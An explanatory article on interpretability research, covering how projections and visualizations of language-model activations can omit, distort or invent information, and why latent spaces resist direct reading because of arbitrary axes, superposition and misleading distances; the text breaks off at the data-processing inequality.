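# What is lost between an AI model's mathematics and its visual explanation, and why latent spaces are hard to interpret

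## What happens between a model's numbers and a picture of them?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. Between input and output it holds only numbers, and a modern model produces far too many for a person to read. Anyone who wants to know how the model reached an answer therefore works from a smaller display, such as a map with dots on it, a heatmap laid over the input, a diagram, or a few lines of text. Interpretability is the research field that makes and tests these displays. In all its methods, the procedure that turns numbers into a display can drop information, alter it, or add patterns that weren't there, and a reader who sees only the display has no direct way to tell.

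### From an activation to the screen

LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, is a convenient example because Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) drew pictures of its internals and documented each step in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*. The model is small and old by current standards, but the steps would be much the same for a larger one.

LLaMA-7B processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through 32 blocks in turn. Each block contains an attention component, which carries information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. A block, or layer, outputs an activation for every token, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. Just as two numbers give a point on a street map, these 4,096 numbers give a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A layer's latent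 space is the space of all the activations it can produce.

Ning and colleagues fed the model 64 passages of 2,048 tokens each, from books written before 1919, and recorded the activations at six places in every block. This produced about 25 million activations, or roughly 100 billion numbers. Each activation contains about 4,000 numbers, but a plot shows it as a dot with only two coordinates and a colour.

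Ning and colleagues turned the model's numbers into pictures using projections, which are rules that map points with many coordinates to points with few, usually two, so that they can be drawn. They first cut each activation from 4,096 numbers to 512 and then to two, mostly by principal component analysis (defined below) and for some plots by UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. They coloured the outputs of attention components blue and those of MLPs red, with lighter shades for later layers. In the plots, blue and red occupy separate regions. Ning and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, nobody had documented this pattern before.

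All of this sounds mechanical, yet every step involved a decision that could change the picture.

A plot depends on which layers and inputs the analyst chooses. For several plots, Ning and colleagues used only the model's "intermediate" blocks, which they took to be 6 to 27 on a count from 0 to 31, a boundary they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Their inputs were old books, so the plots are not evidence of how the model represents computer code, for example. Gaps in the inputs can even reverse a chart's message. *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) gives an example from ordinary statistics, in which the world's total energy use appears to fall sharply in 2012 because far fewer countries have a record for that year. If the analyst plots the average instead of the total, energy use appears to jump, because the countries that remain are rich ones that always used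 more. Neither line chart shows that records are missing. McNutt and colleagues call such a chart a visualization mirage, meaning that a quick reading supports a message that a closer look at the chart, the data or the analysis would undermine.

In LLaMA-7B, the first token of a passage usually has a far longer activation than the other tokens, where length means distance from the origin. Including it in a plot can squeeze the remaining dots into a clump, so Ning and colleagues often left it out. Later layers also have longer activations than earlier ones and would otherwise dominate the plot, so for some plots the researchers rescaled every activation to length one, which keeps its direction but discards its length. To reduce clutter, they also averaged over passages or over positions in the passage, so a dot in an averaged plot may not correspond to any activation the model produced.

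The computer then draws the dots, painting some on top of others where they overlap. *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design* (Kindlmann and Scheidegger, 2014) plots one set of taxi pick-ups and drop-offs in two colours, then plots it again with only the order of the list changed. The two maps give visibly different impressions of where people get in and where they get out. List order can affect a map of red and blue activations in the same way.

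The last step is for a person to interpret the picture. When Ning and colleagues plotted LLaMA-7B's activations by position in the passage, the early positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud of later ones. They point out that the plot cannot show whether the tail is how the model keeps track of word order, whether it arises because the outputs of attention grow more alike as more text comes before them, or both.

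### Four kinds of loss

These problems need different remedies, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of loss. *Omission* means that something in the model is missing from the picture. For example, scaling every activation to length one removes the differences in their lengths. *Distortion* means that something in the model is shown incorrectly, as when two pairs of points are equally far apart in the latent space but the map draws one pair twice as far apart as the other. *Invention* means that the picture contains a visible pattern with no counterpart in the model. *Misreading* means that the picture is right but the reader draws a wrong inference from it, such as taking the tail in the LLaMA-7B plot for proof of a mechanism. A better projection does not correct misreading, and careful reading cannot recover what a projection has left out.

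Sometimes the person drawing a plot has to choose which information to lose. Including the oversized first token makes differences among the other tokens too small to see, but removing it hides the layer's most extreme behavior.

Kindlmann and Scheidegger's paper makes the first three kinds of loss more exact. They separate the data from its representation in a computer (a set of taxi rides has no order, but a list of them does) and both of these from the picture. Write r for the step from data to representation, v for the step from representation to picture, α for a change in the data and ω for a change in the picture. Their whole scheme rests on one equation:

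v ∘ r₂ ∘ α = ω ∘ v ∘ r₁

Each side of the equation reads from right to left. On the left, someone changes the data, stores it and draws it. On the right, someone stores the original data, draws it and then changes the picture. The equation pairs each change in the data with the change in the picture that gives the same result. It has two r's because the designer rarely controls which representation of the data they receive. Kindlmann and Scheidegger derive three principles from the equation, two of them by asking what happens when either the data or the picture stays the same.

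Under Kindlmann and Scheidegger's Principle of Unambiguous Data Depiction, a change in the data should change the picture. They call a change that leaves the picture the same a *confuser*. Under their Principle of Representation Invariance, the picture should not change when the same data is stored differently. A change in storage that does alter the picture is a *hallucinator*, as with the shuffled taxi list. They suggest extending this second principle to random seeds and adjustable parameters, which matters for maps of latent spaces because some projection methods start from random numbers.

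Their third principle, Visual-Data Correspondence, is that an important change in the data should produce a noticeable and fitting change in the picture, and vice versa. A picture has a *jumbler* when an important change in the data produces a change on the screen that nobody can interpret. It has a *misleader* when an obvious change on the screen corresponds to something trivial or obscure in the data. Their example of a misleader is a map that shows unemployment, binned from low to high, in unrelated hues. Swapping two of the hues leaves the map looking just as sensible, though swapping "low" and "high" in the data would be nonsense.

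Omission corresponds to a confuser that hides something important. Invention can come from a hallucinator or a misleader; Kindlmann and Scheidegger trace suggestions of "non-existent facts" to both. Distortion is closest to a jumbler, though the fit is loose. In *Algebraic Visualization Design for Pedagogy*, an account of teaching with the scheme, Kindlmann and Scheidegger report that students found jumblers and misleaders hard to tell apart, and they consider merging them under a single name. Misreading mostly falls outside the scheme, because the equation covers the impression a picture makes but not a bad inference drawn from a correct impression.

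A confuser is not a defect in itself. In their teaching paper, Kindlmann and Scheidegger hold that "any sufficiently interesting visualization must have confusers", and they count dimensionality reduction among the methods that cannot avoid them. Mehta, Kindlmann and Kale (2025) support this in *Designing for Disclosure in Data Visualizations* with a survey of 425 examples from visualization research papers. All 425 used at least one operation that hides or distorts part of the original data, such as averaging, sampling or smoothing. Mehta and colleagues call the difference between the information in a dataset and the information in its picture the disclosure gap. They picked the examples for variety, and only among static, flat pictures of tabular data, so the survey gives no rate for charts in general, but it suggests that a picture without a gap is at least unusual.

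Someone has to decide which changes α matter and which may go unseen, because the equation does not determine this. Kindlmann and Scheidegger state explicitly that two users of the same data may decide differently. For a picture that is supposed to explain a model, the changes that matter are, as an obvious candidate, changes in the activation that change the model's answer.

### Ninety-nine per cent of the variance

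The most common summary of a projection's quality is based on variance rather than that criterion. The method most closely tied to variance is principal component analysis (PCA).

Take a large set of activations and subtract their mean. The first principal component is the direction along which they vary most. The second is the direction, at right angles to the first, along which they vary most of what remains, and so on through all the dimensions. A two-dimensional PCA plot keeps each point's position along the first two components and throws the other positions away. (Ning and colleagues skip the subtraction, in order to keep the origin in place, so the leading axis of their plots may partly reflect where the cloud of points sits as well as how it spreads.)

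To measure what the plot keeps, rebuild each original point xᵢ as well as possible from its two remaining coordinates, call the result x̂ᵢ, and write x̄ for the mean of all the points. The fraction of variance explained is

1 − Σᵢ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σᵢ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

or 1 minus the squared error of the rebuilding divided by the total variance. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the rebuilding does no better than guessing the mean every time. For PCA the fraction is simply the variance along the components kept, divided by the variance along all of them.

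Suppose a layer produces only three numbers, which are uncorrelated, each average zero, and have variances of 90, 9 and 1. The principal components are then the three coordinates, in that order. A plot of the first two keeps (90 + 9) / (90 + 9 + 1), or 99%, of the variance, which most people would accept.

But suppose the model answers "yes" when the third coordinate is positive and "no" when it is negative. The inputs (12, −2, 0.8) and (12, −2, −0.8) appear at the same point on the plot, yet the model gives them opposite answers. The same problem can occur at any other point. If the third coordinate is independent of the other two and positive half the time, a reader using the plot can guess the model's answers no better than chance. A plot of the third coordinate alone would explain only 1% of the variance, but a reader could use it to predict every answer. Under the algebraic criteria,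 flipping the sign of the third coordinate is a confuser, and it is the only change that affects the model's answer.

The reason is that variance measures how widely the numbers spread, whereas the answer depends on which numbers the later layers use. If we multiply the third coordinate by ten and divide the next layer's weight on it by ten, the model computes exactly what it did before. But the coordinate's variance becomes 100, the largest of all, so the plot of the top two components now shows the answer, even though it explains only about 95% of the variance.

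This constructed case proves only that a high fraction is no guarantee. In a real model, the widest directions may well carry much of what the model uses, but how often they do has to be measured. Ning and colleagues warn that PCA treats variance as meaningful structure, an assumption that can fail. They also judge that cutting 4,096 numbers to 512 had minimal impact on their results, but that judgement is about their pictures and doesn't establish whether the model could still do its work with the 512 numbers.

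PCA's second weakness is that a dot's position is hard to interpret. In a scatter plot of two measurements, moving a dot to the right means a larger value of one measurement. In a PCA plot, it means a particular mixture of changes in all the original coordinates. Kindlmann and Scheidegger count PCA as having a misleader because the movement is easy to see but its meaning in the data is not obvious.

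### Faithful and plausible explanations

Even a picture that reproduced a layer's activations perfectly might not explain what the model does with them. In *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, Sankaran (2024) distinguishes rich visualizations, which show more of the data, from interpretable models, which show more of the model.

A successful explanation is usually called *faithful*. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and *plausible* if it convinces people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction. If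 the explanation is convincing but wrong, it may be worse than having none.

Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a deceptive heatmap system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the heatmap looks sensible and distrust it when it does not, and their decisions improve, even though the highlighted words have no connection with the model's reasoning. So a study in which people perform better with an explanation may show that the explanation is useful, but it does not show that the explanation is faithful. Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg note that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

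Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that a striking graphic makes viewers feel strongly that they understand a phenomenon, whether or not it represents the phenomenon faithfully. They add that researchers who work by looking at examples can unintentionally choose ones that confirm their expectations.

Nobody can measure an explanation's faithfulness directly, because a model's "reasoning process" isn't available in a form to compare the explanation with. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers used many different tests, which all rested on the same three assumptions and mostly served to prove methods unfaithful by counter-example. They expected that to continue, because an interpretation is an approximation and loses information by definition. They proposed grading faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. *Enhancing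 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such tests, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with verdicts that can vary across tasks and models.

### Interpretation before anyone looks

Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, argues that the technical work of making a picture of a model involves interpreting the model twice, before any viewer interprets the picture.

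The first interpretation is dimensionality reduction. High-dimensional spaces have no equivalent in everyday experience, so someone must restate them in two or three dimensions before people can understand them intuitively. The second is regularization, which Offert discusses for images that researchers generate to show what a neuron (a single unit of the network) responds to. The method adjusts an image, pixel by pixel, until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. Without further guidance, the result is often meaningless high-frequency noise. Researchers therefore add a preference for images that resemble natural photographs. Recognisable shapes then appear, but their resemblance to photographs comes from the preference the researchers added.

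This rests on Offert's idea that a model's internal states are "non-concepts", which people have no word or image for and can describe only in terms of other things. His example is a model that represents words as points in a space and answers analogy questions. The ideal answer may be a point between all the words in the vocabulary, so the model returns a ranking of nearby words, none of which is quite the answer.

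Offert illustrates the danger with open_nsfw, a network that Yahoo built to detect pornographic images. Gabriel Goh generated the images that the network rated least pornographic, and they were pastoral scenes with hills and streams. Goh thought the likeliest reason was that the training data used such scenes as negative examples. In Offert's view, the absence of pornography has no look of its own, and training gave it one. Some of the scenery may instead have come from a second network, which Goh's technique uses to make the generated images look natural, and we can't tell from the images alone which source produced it.

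Offert's essay is short and conceptual, with no measurements, and his point about regularization applies more to generated images than to maps of dots (although rescaling and averaging activations also help make a plot legible). His argument doesn't show that the resulting pictures are wrong. The choices behind them are in the code, so anyone who has it can vary them and see what changes. He advises showing many images instead of using a single one to stand for an internal state. Leavitt and Morcos retell an example that supports him, in which a neuron responds to images of random static, but the one "optimal" image for it may be a plain grey square.

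## Why can a latent space not be read directly?

A reader who distrusts projections could look at the raw activation instead, which for LLaMA-7B is 4,096 numbers per token, with nothing averaged, rescaled or dropped. The reader could read this list like a row in a spreadsheet only if each number measured one thing. Failing that, each property would at least need its own direction, similar inputs would have to lie close together, and people would need words for what the directions measure. Latent spaces can fail all of these conditions, and a better display would not help because the problem is in the numbers themselves.

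### The axes are arbitrary

In a simple example, a layer passes only two numbers to the next. The first is 1 when a text is in French, and the second is 1 when it contains computer code. A unit in the next layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Its weights are (1, 0), so it responds to French.

If we rotate the latent space by 45 degrees, French text moves from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), and code moves from (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71). If we also rotate the unit's weights, to (0.71, 0.71), its result is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for French and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 for code, as before. The model behaves identically, but a reader who looks only at the second number sees 0.71 in both cases and can't tell French from code.

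The trick works in any number of dimensions. Let h be an activation, W the next layer's weights and R a rotation, which its transpose Rᵀ undoes. If the model produces Rh instead of h, and the next layer uses WRᵀ instead of W, then

(WRᵀ)(Rh) = W(RᵀR)h = Wh

and every later number stays the same. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make the argument for a linear transformation M that the next weights undo, which covers stretching as well as rotation. They conclude that there is no point in studying the individual coordinates of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a model. They put the residual stream in the same class. This is the running total from which each block of a language model reads and to which it adds its output.

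Some layers do have natural axes. The MLPs in a language model apply a simple function to each number separately, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Rotating the numbers before that step gives a different result from rotating them afterwards, so the next layer cannot undo the rotation. Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for the axes of such layers. They report that even these neurons rarely correspond to a single clean feature in large language models.

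People find patterns so readily that they can easily overlook how little an axis may mean. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a test by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model. Annotators looked for a common theme in the sentences that scored highest on one axis of the latent space. They found one in 80% of the sets from 25 axes, but also in 82% of the sets from 33 random directions. For sets of random sentences the rate was 14%. The test has no confidence intervals, but its results are no evidence that BERT's axes meant more than other directions. For one axis, annotators confidently gave three incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of text.

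### Can data alone fix the axes?

If the axes a model uses are arbitrary, an algorithm might be able to find better ones. Research on disentanglement looks for such axes. Its premise is that a few independent factors, such as an object's position and colour, generate each image, and that a good representation should give each factor its own coordinate. Unsupervised disentanglement tries to learn this representation from images whose factors have not been labelled.

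Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible for arbitrary data. A small case shows why. Suppose two independent factors, position z₁ and brightness z₂, each follow the same bell curve centred on zero, and define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The new quantities u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A program that converts u₁ and u₂ back to position and brightness before drawing produces exactly the same collection of images as one that starts from z₁ and z₂. An algorithm given only the images therefore has no basis for choosing between the two pairs. If its coordinates match one pair, each coordinate mixes the two quantities in the other pair.

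The theorem extends this to any number of independent factors above one, provided that their distribution has a density. There are then infinitely many one-to-one maps f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although nearly everywhere each component of f(z) depends on every component of z. This holds even if the factors don't follow bell curves, because one can stretch each factor until it does, rotate, and then reverse the stretching. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that more images don't help, since even infinite data would fit both explanations equally well.

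Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models to see what happens in practice. The models covered every combination of six methods, six strengths of each method's main setting, seven sets of simple images with known factors, and 50 random seeds. They then used six measures to score how well each model had separated the factors. On average, the choice of method accounted for 37% of the variance in the scores, method and setting together accounted for 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Two runs of the same program on the same images could therefore differ greatly in how readable their coordinates were.

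The researchers also could not find a way to pick out the good runs without labels. They chose settings by their score on one data set and measure, then applied them to a different data set and measure. These settings did at least as well as randomly chosen ones in only 54.9% of trials. These were small models of simple images, so the percentages don't carry over to language models, but the underlying difficulty does not depend on size.

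Identifying the original axes requires an assumption about the data. Two independent features that follow bell curves of equal width form a round cloud of points, with nothing to mark the original axes. If each feature is instead zero most of the time, most points lie on one axis or another, so the cloud looks like a cross and a rotation is visible. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that they can recover independent sources from a linear mixture if the sources do not follow bell curves. This generally fails for nonlinear mixtures, though Locatello and colleagues point to work that makes recovery possible with extra information, such as the order of observations in time.

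More recent results also provide certainty only under particular assumptions or with particular kinds of access. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Liu that an algorithm can recover the hidden directions of a certain class of functions, even when there are more directions than dimensions, but the algorithm has to choose its own inputs and observe the outputs. They also cite an analysis by Cui and colleagues of sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. In the cases Cui and colleagues could solve exactly, the best possible dictionary contained the true features only when those features were extremely sparse. A method may therefore rebuild the activations well using the wrong directions.

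### More features than dimensions

Features that are at right angles stay at right angles when the space is rotated, so some set of axes would still give each feature its own axis. In superposition, a model represents more features than the space has dimensions, so the features cannot all be at right angles and no such set of axes exists.

The idea builds on the *linear representation hypothesis*, according to which a model represents each feature as a direction in latent space and an activation is a weighted sum of these directions:

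h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. A space with m dimensions can have at most m directions at right angles to each other. If a model represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and reading along one of them also picks up part of the others.

The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane. Elhage and colleagues saw this layout emerge in trained toy models, and Shi and colleagues work through the arithmetic. Place three arrows of length one at 120 degrees to each other:

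w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Reading a feature means multiplying the activation by that feature's arrow, entry by entry, and adding the results. If only feature 1 is present, with strength t, the activation is (t, 0) and the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Features can't have negative strength in this example, so a ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero and leaves t, 0 and 0, the correct strengths. The plane stores three features, and any one of them can be recovered without error when it is the only one present.

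If two features are present with strength t, the same procedure gives t/2 for each of them and zero for the third, so it identifies the right features but halves their strength. And if all three are present with strength t, the activation is

t(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) = (t − t/2 − t/2, 0) = (0, 0)

which is also the activation for no features at all. More generally, adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged. Kindlmann and Scheidegger would call this a confuser if it happened in a picture. Here it happens inside the model, before anyone draws anything, and no later layer can undo it.

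A reader who knows that at least one of the three features is always absent can recover the other two exactly, including their strengths, because only one combination fits the activation. This requires a more sophisticated procedure than the simple reading with a ReLU. If all three features can be present at once, no procedure can recover them exactly.

Training can produce such an arrangement because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere, and occasional interference adds less to the network's total error than leaving a feature out. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five made-up features, of differing importance, into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the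 features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies a version in which all features matter equally and sorts the outcomes by how many features the network represents. Directions must overlap once the network represents more features than there are dimensions. In an intermediate regime, the network overlaps some features while still dropping others, so a reader of such a layer would find some signals mixed and others missing.

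Elhage and colleagues credited earlier speculation about superposition and presented their own contribution as a direct demonstration in artificial networks. They warned that it was very unclear what would generalize to real ones, and that caution still holds four years later. Shi and colleagues reviewed fifty questions that Elhage and colleagues and a later research agenda had left open. They list as still unanswered whether superposition actually describes trained models or is only a useful way of thinking about them. To settle this for a given layer, someone would have to list more features than the layer has dimensions and show that one procedure can read them all back. Shi and colleagues found no study that had done this for a trained network.

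The most commonly cited evidence for superposition is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as superposition predicts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rotated French-and-code example produces mixed neurons with no overlap at all, and small models can develop them even with enough dimensions to give every feature its own. Liu and colleagues provide a more quantitative clue. They derived from a toy model that prediction error should fall in proportion to 1/m as the width m grows, and when they fitted language models they found an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. However, they measured overlap only in the last step of the model, where it turns activations into words.

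### Features that are not single directions

Each feature described so far is a direction, and a point further along it has more of that feature. Days of the week don't fit this pattern well, because Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature needs more than one dimension. A two-dimensional feature that splits into independent parts, as a location might split into latitude and longitude, counts as separate features. So does a feature that splits into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation or shift makes either kind of split possible. Points on a circle qualify because knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to two values, and both coordinates are usually nonzero.

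Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping sparse autoencoder dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, then rebuilding activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Days and months also formed circles in the larger Mistral 7B. The researchers then tested whether models used the circles for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying only the circular part of an activation from one prompt to another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer.

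However, a clean circle does not prove that the model uses it. GPT-2 has clean circles, but Shi and colleagues note that it answered only 8 of 49 such questions about days correctly. They also describe work by Prieto and colleagues, who obtained a similar circle by compressing twelve ordinary one-dimensional features that tended to occur together. A circle that looks like one feature could therefore be several one-dimensional features.

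Researchers also disagree about what lies between the days on the circle. Engels and colleagues found that mentioning an early hour moved the representation slightly towards the previous day and a late hour towards the next, as if the points between days stood for times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, based mainly on tests of Llama-3.1-8B. They confirmed the small shifts, but these were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They found that the model represents the hour almost entirely at right angles to the plane of the circle. Moving an activation around the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train, but moving it along the separate direction for early and late changed the prediction by one or two hours.

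Gupta and colleagues also collected nearly 50,000 snippets of web text that ended in the name of a day. The model's activations for these snippets formed seven clusters with empty space between them. The ring is a curve that researchers drew through these clusters, so the idea that a position halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday means "Tuesday night" comes from the curve rather than from the model.

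In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee and colleagues studied how a language model decides where to break a line in text of fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. They found that the model represents the count along an open curve that winds through several dimensions. A straight line would have to be long to hold a hundred distinguishable positions, but a winding curve can keep neighbouring counts apart in a small space. As a result, no single "character count" direction works well. Shi and colleagues report that dictionary methods split the curve into pieces, so a reader who examines one piece sees a detector for a certain range of counts and no sign of the curve.

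### Distances that mislead

A reader who gives up on naming directions in a latent space may still try to compare points. Maps of latent spaces make it easy to assume that the model treats two inputs as similar if their activations lie close together.

Rotations are harmless here because they preserve every distance and angle. But the next layer can also undo a stretch, which can change both. For example, a recommender system might store a list of numbers for each user and each film. It predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). People often compare such vectors by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For these films it is 0, so they look unrelated.

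Multiplying the first number of every film by 10 and dividing the first number of every user by 10 changes no predictions. The films become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine similarity is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98, so they look almost identical. If we instead divide the films' first number by 10 and multiply the users' by 10, the predictions still don't change, but the similarity becomes −0.98 and the films look like opposites.

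Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) made this argument in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They analysed linear models of this kind, whose training results can be written down exactly. With one common penalty on large weights, training leaves the stretching free, so the cosine similarities are arbitrary. With another, training fixes the similarities, but they depend on the choice of penalty, which few users of the finished vectors know about. The proof covers linear models only. Deeper networks leave less freedom in some layers, so their cosine similarities may be less arbitrary, but they are not necessarily meaningful.

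Generative models, which turn a point in latent space into something like an image, have a related problem. The same small step can change the image a great deal in one region and hardly at all in another. In one dimension, suppose the model computes z³ from the latent coordinate z. Moving z from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the output by 0.007, but moving it from 2.0 to 2.1 changes the output by 1.261, about 180 times as much. In many dimensions, the squared change in the output for a small latent step dz is approximately

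dzᵀ JᵀJ dz

where the matrix J records how fast each output number changes with each latent coordinate. Because J varies from place to place, latent space behaves like a landscape drawn on a flat map without contour lines. The shortest route between two points, counting how much the image changes along the way, is often a curve. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2018) proposed measuring distances like this in *Latent Space Oddity*. They also took account of the model's uncertainty, so that a route through a region without training data counts as long, even if it looks short on the flat map.

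Gupta and colleagues found the same unevenness in a language model. They moved an early activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday ring in equal steps and recorded the effect on the output. The output barely changed close to a weekday but changed quickly between two weekdays. The change was smoother when they did this near the end of the model. Part of this pattern may simply reflect the vocabulary's seven separate words for the days, but a weaker version remained when the researchers removed those words from the output. Two points a centimetre apart on a plot of this ring could therefore have nearly the same effect on the output or quite different effects, depending on where they lie.

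### Features without names

A reader who has found the right direction may still not be able to say what it stands for. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property that people can understand, but hesitated because this would leave out too much. They point out that if a model that predicts protein shapes found an important chemical structure, people might not understand it at first. This is close to Offert's "non-concepts", except that there is now some experimental evidence.

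In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined directions in the language model Gemma 2 2B that sparse autoencoders mark as active unusually often, on more than a tenth of all tokens. Some seemed to change their meaning from text to text. One pair of opposite directions separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

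To test this, Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along such directions while it continued a text. A second language model then judged which of the pair's two meanings the continuation matched. When guided by examples from the same text, the judge found the answer unclear in 2 to 5% of cases for the pairs that responded best, compared with 53 to 80% when the examples came from other texts. These directions may work as temporary labels for whatever the text is about, much as "x" stands for different numbers in different equations. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that each direction instead has a single general meaning too abstract for people to recognise. Either way, a fixed caption for the direction would be wrong most of the time.

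Other directions in the same model were hard to describe for a different reason. They mostly promoted odd word fragments that the model had hardly seen in training, and looking at the texts that activated them didn't help. Their role became clearer only when Sun and colleagues removed them and measured the result. One strongly affected how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next words, that is, how confident its predictions were. People can describe confidence in words, but they couldn't have identified this role from example texts because confidence isn't a topic.

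Models of scientific data offer a harder test because their subjects already have an established vocabulary. Shi and colleagues describe a study that extracted over 20,000 candidate features from one layer of a model that simulates fluids. The features recurred in similar flows, but only intermittently, and they did not correspond to the quantities physicists normally use. This might mean that the model had learned useful quantities nobody has named, or equally that the extraction method had divided the model's features incorrectly. Comparing the features with textbook physics can't show which explanation is right.

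### Hard to read or impossible to read?

Much of what models represent is surprisingly easy to find if you know what to look for. In word embeddings, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Engels and colleagues list similar evidence from newer models, where straight directions represent the positions of pieces in a network that plays the board game Othello, whether statements are true, the latitude and longitude of places, and the birth years of people.

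Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect features to lie along directions. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can pick out such a feature in a single step. A more complicated format would generally take several layers to decode, making it inefficient for the model and awkward for people to interpret.

Researchers usually look for such directions with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns one weight for each coordinate from labelled examples. A probe can work with arbitrary axes because if the activations h are rotated by R, rotating the probe's weights v in the same way gives the same result, (Rv)·(Rh) = v·h. The labels supply the information that is missing from the data alone, according to the theorem of Locatello and colleagues.

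Some directions have a clear meaning even without labels. Sun and colleagues found directions near the end of Gemma 2 2B that raise or lower the probability of words with a particular first letter. For one direction, 98 of the 100 words it affected most began with R. Other directions track how far the current word is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Single neurons can also have a clear meaning. Shi and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that detect French text. Removing one such neuron increased the model's error on French by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, so the larger model's neuron was a good indicator of French text but not essential to the model's performance on it.

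Critics of the linear representation hypothesis mostly attack the strong claim that *all* concepts are linear, which has counterexamples. Shi and colleagues adopt a distinction between this claim and the weak claim that *some* are, which has plenty of support. The circles count against the strong claim, but Engels and colleagues still call them linear in one sense, because each lies in a small flat subspace. Reading a position on a circle takes two probes. For most curved features, then, the difficulty is knowing how many directions to read together.

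A probe can test only for a property that someone has already named, and a failed probe doesn't show that the feature is absent. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that share one line, with h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is either 0 or 1. The best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. If each is present 1% of the time, a nonlinear readout that takes the positive part of h for one and the negative part for the other explains 99%. Even without training, suitable random networks allow a linear readout of whether any two inputs are on together, so a probe that finds such a combination in a trained model doesn't show that the model uses it.

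Reading a latent space is strictly impossible only in a few specific cases. Without labels or assumptions, no method can find the true axes for every possible data set, however much data it has, though *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* acknowledges that real data may have enough structure for some models to find them anyway. And when two combinations of features produce the same activation, as with all three arrows and no arrows, no decoder can tell them apart. How often this happens in real models is unknown. In toy models, training favours layouts in which overlapping features rarely occur together. If large models are similar, such collisions should be uncommon on ordinary text and more likely on inputs that combine features in unusual ways.

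## Must every simpler explanation leave something out?

Jacovi and Goldberg assumed that an interpretation loses information. Other researchers have tried to prove it, or at least to argue for it step by step. Their central argument is valid, but one of its premises is false for some models. Even where the argument succeeds, the lost information may not matter to the reader.

### What an earlier step removes

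In information theory, the mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits that Y reveals about X, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose someone produces Y from X, and then Z from Y without looking at X again. The *data-processing inequality* then holds:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

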